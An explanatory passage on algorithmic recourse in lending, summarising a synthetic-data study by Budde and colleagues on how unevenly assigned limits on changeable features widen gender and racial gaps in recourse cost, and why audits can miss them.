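Limits may also be unevenly distributed. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example in which everyone can change only two features. These are more likely to be income and savings for people with a "privileged" profile, and the amount and duration of the loan for everyone else. The researchers assign the privileged profile in three ways: at random, to the top quarter of earners, or mostly by race, with 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people getting it. Race is a random label in these data and affects no other feature.

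Before any limits were applied, women had higher recourse costs and less plausible recommendations than men. Even randomly assigned limits widened these gaps, and income-based assignment widened them further because income and gender are correlated in the data. When the profiles depended on race, gaps also appeared between racial groups, and non-white women had especially high recourse costs and especially implausible recommendations.

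The racial gaps follow from how the researchers assigned the limits, so they are not evidence that real applicants face such gaps. But the example shows that an audit can miss them. If a bank assumed that everyone could change all four features, it would find no racial difference in these data, because race affects neither the other features nor the model's decisions.

Even an audit that included the limits could miss part of the burden. Budde and colleagues compare groups by unweighted l2 cost, which assigns a given rise in income the same cost for everyone. If one group found that rise twice as hard, perhaps because its members had less free time to work, the audit would still record the same cost for both groups. To detect the difference, the bank would need to ask people in each group how hard the changes are.
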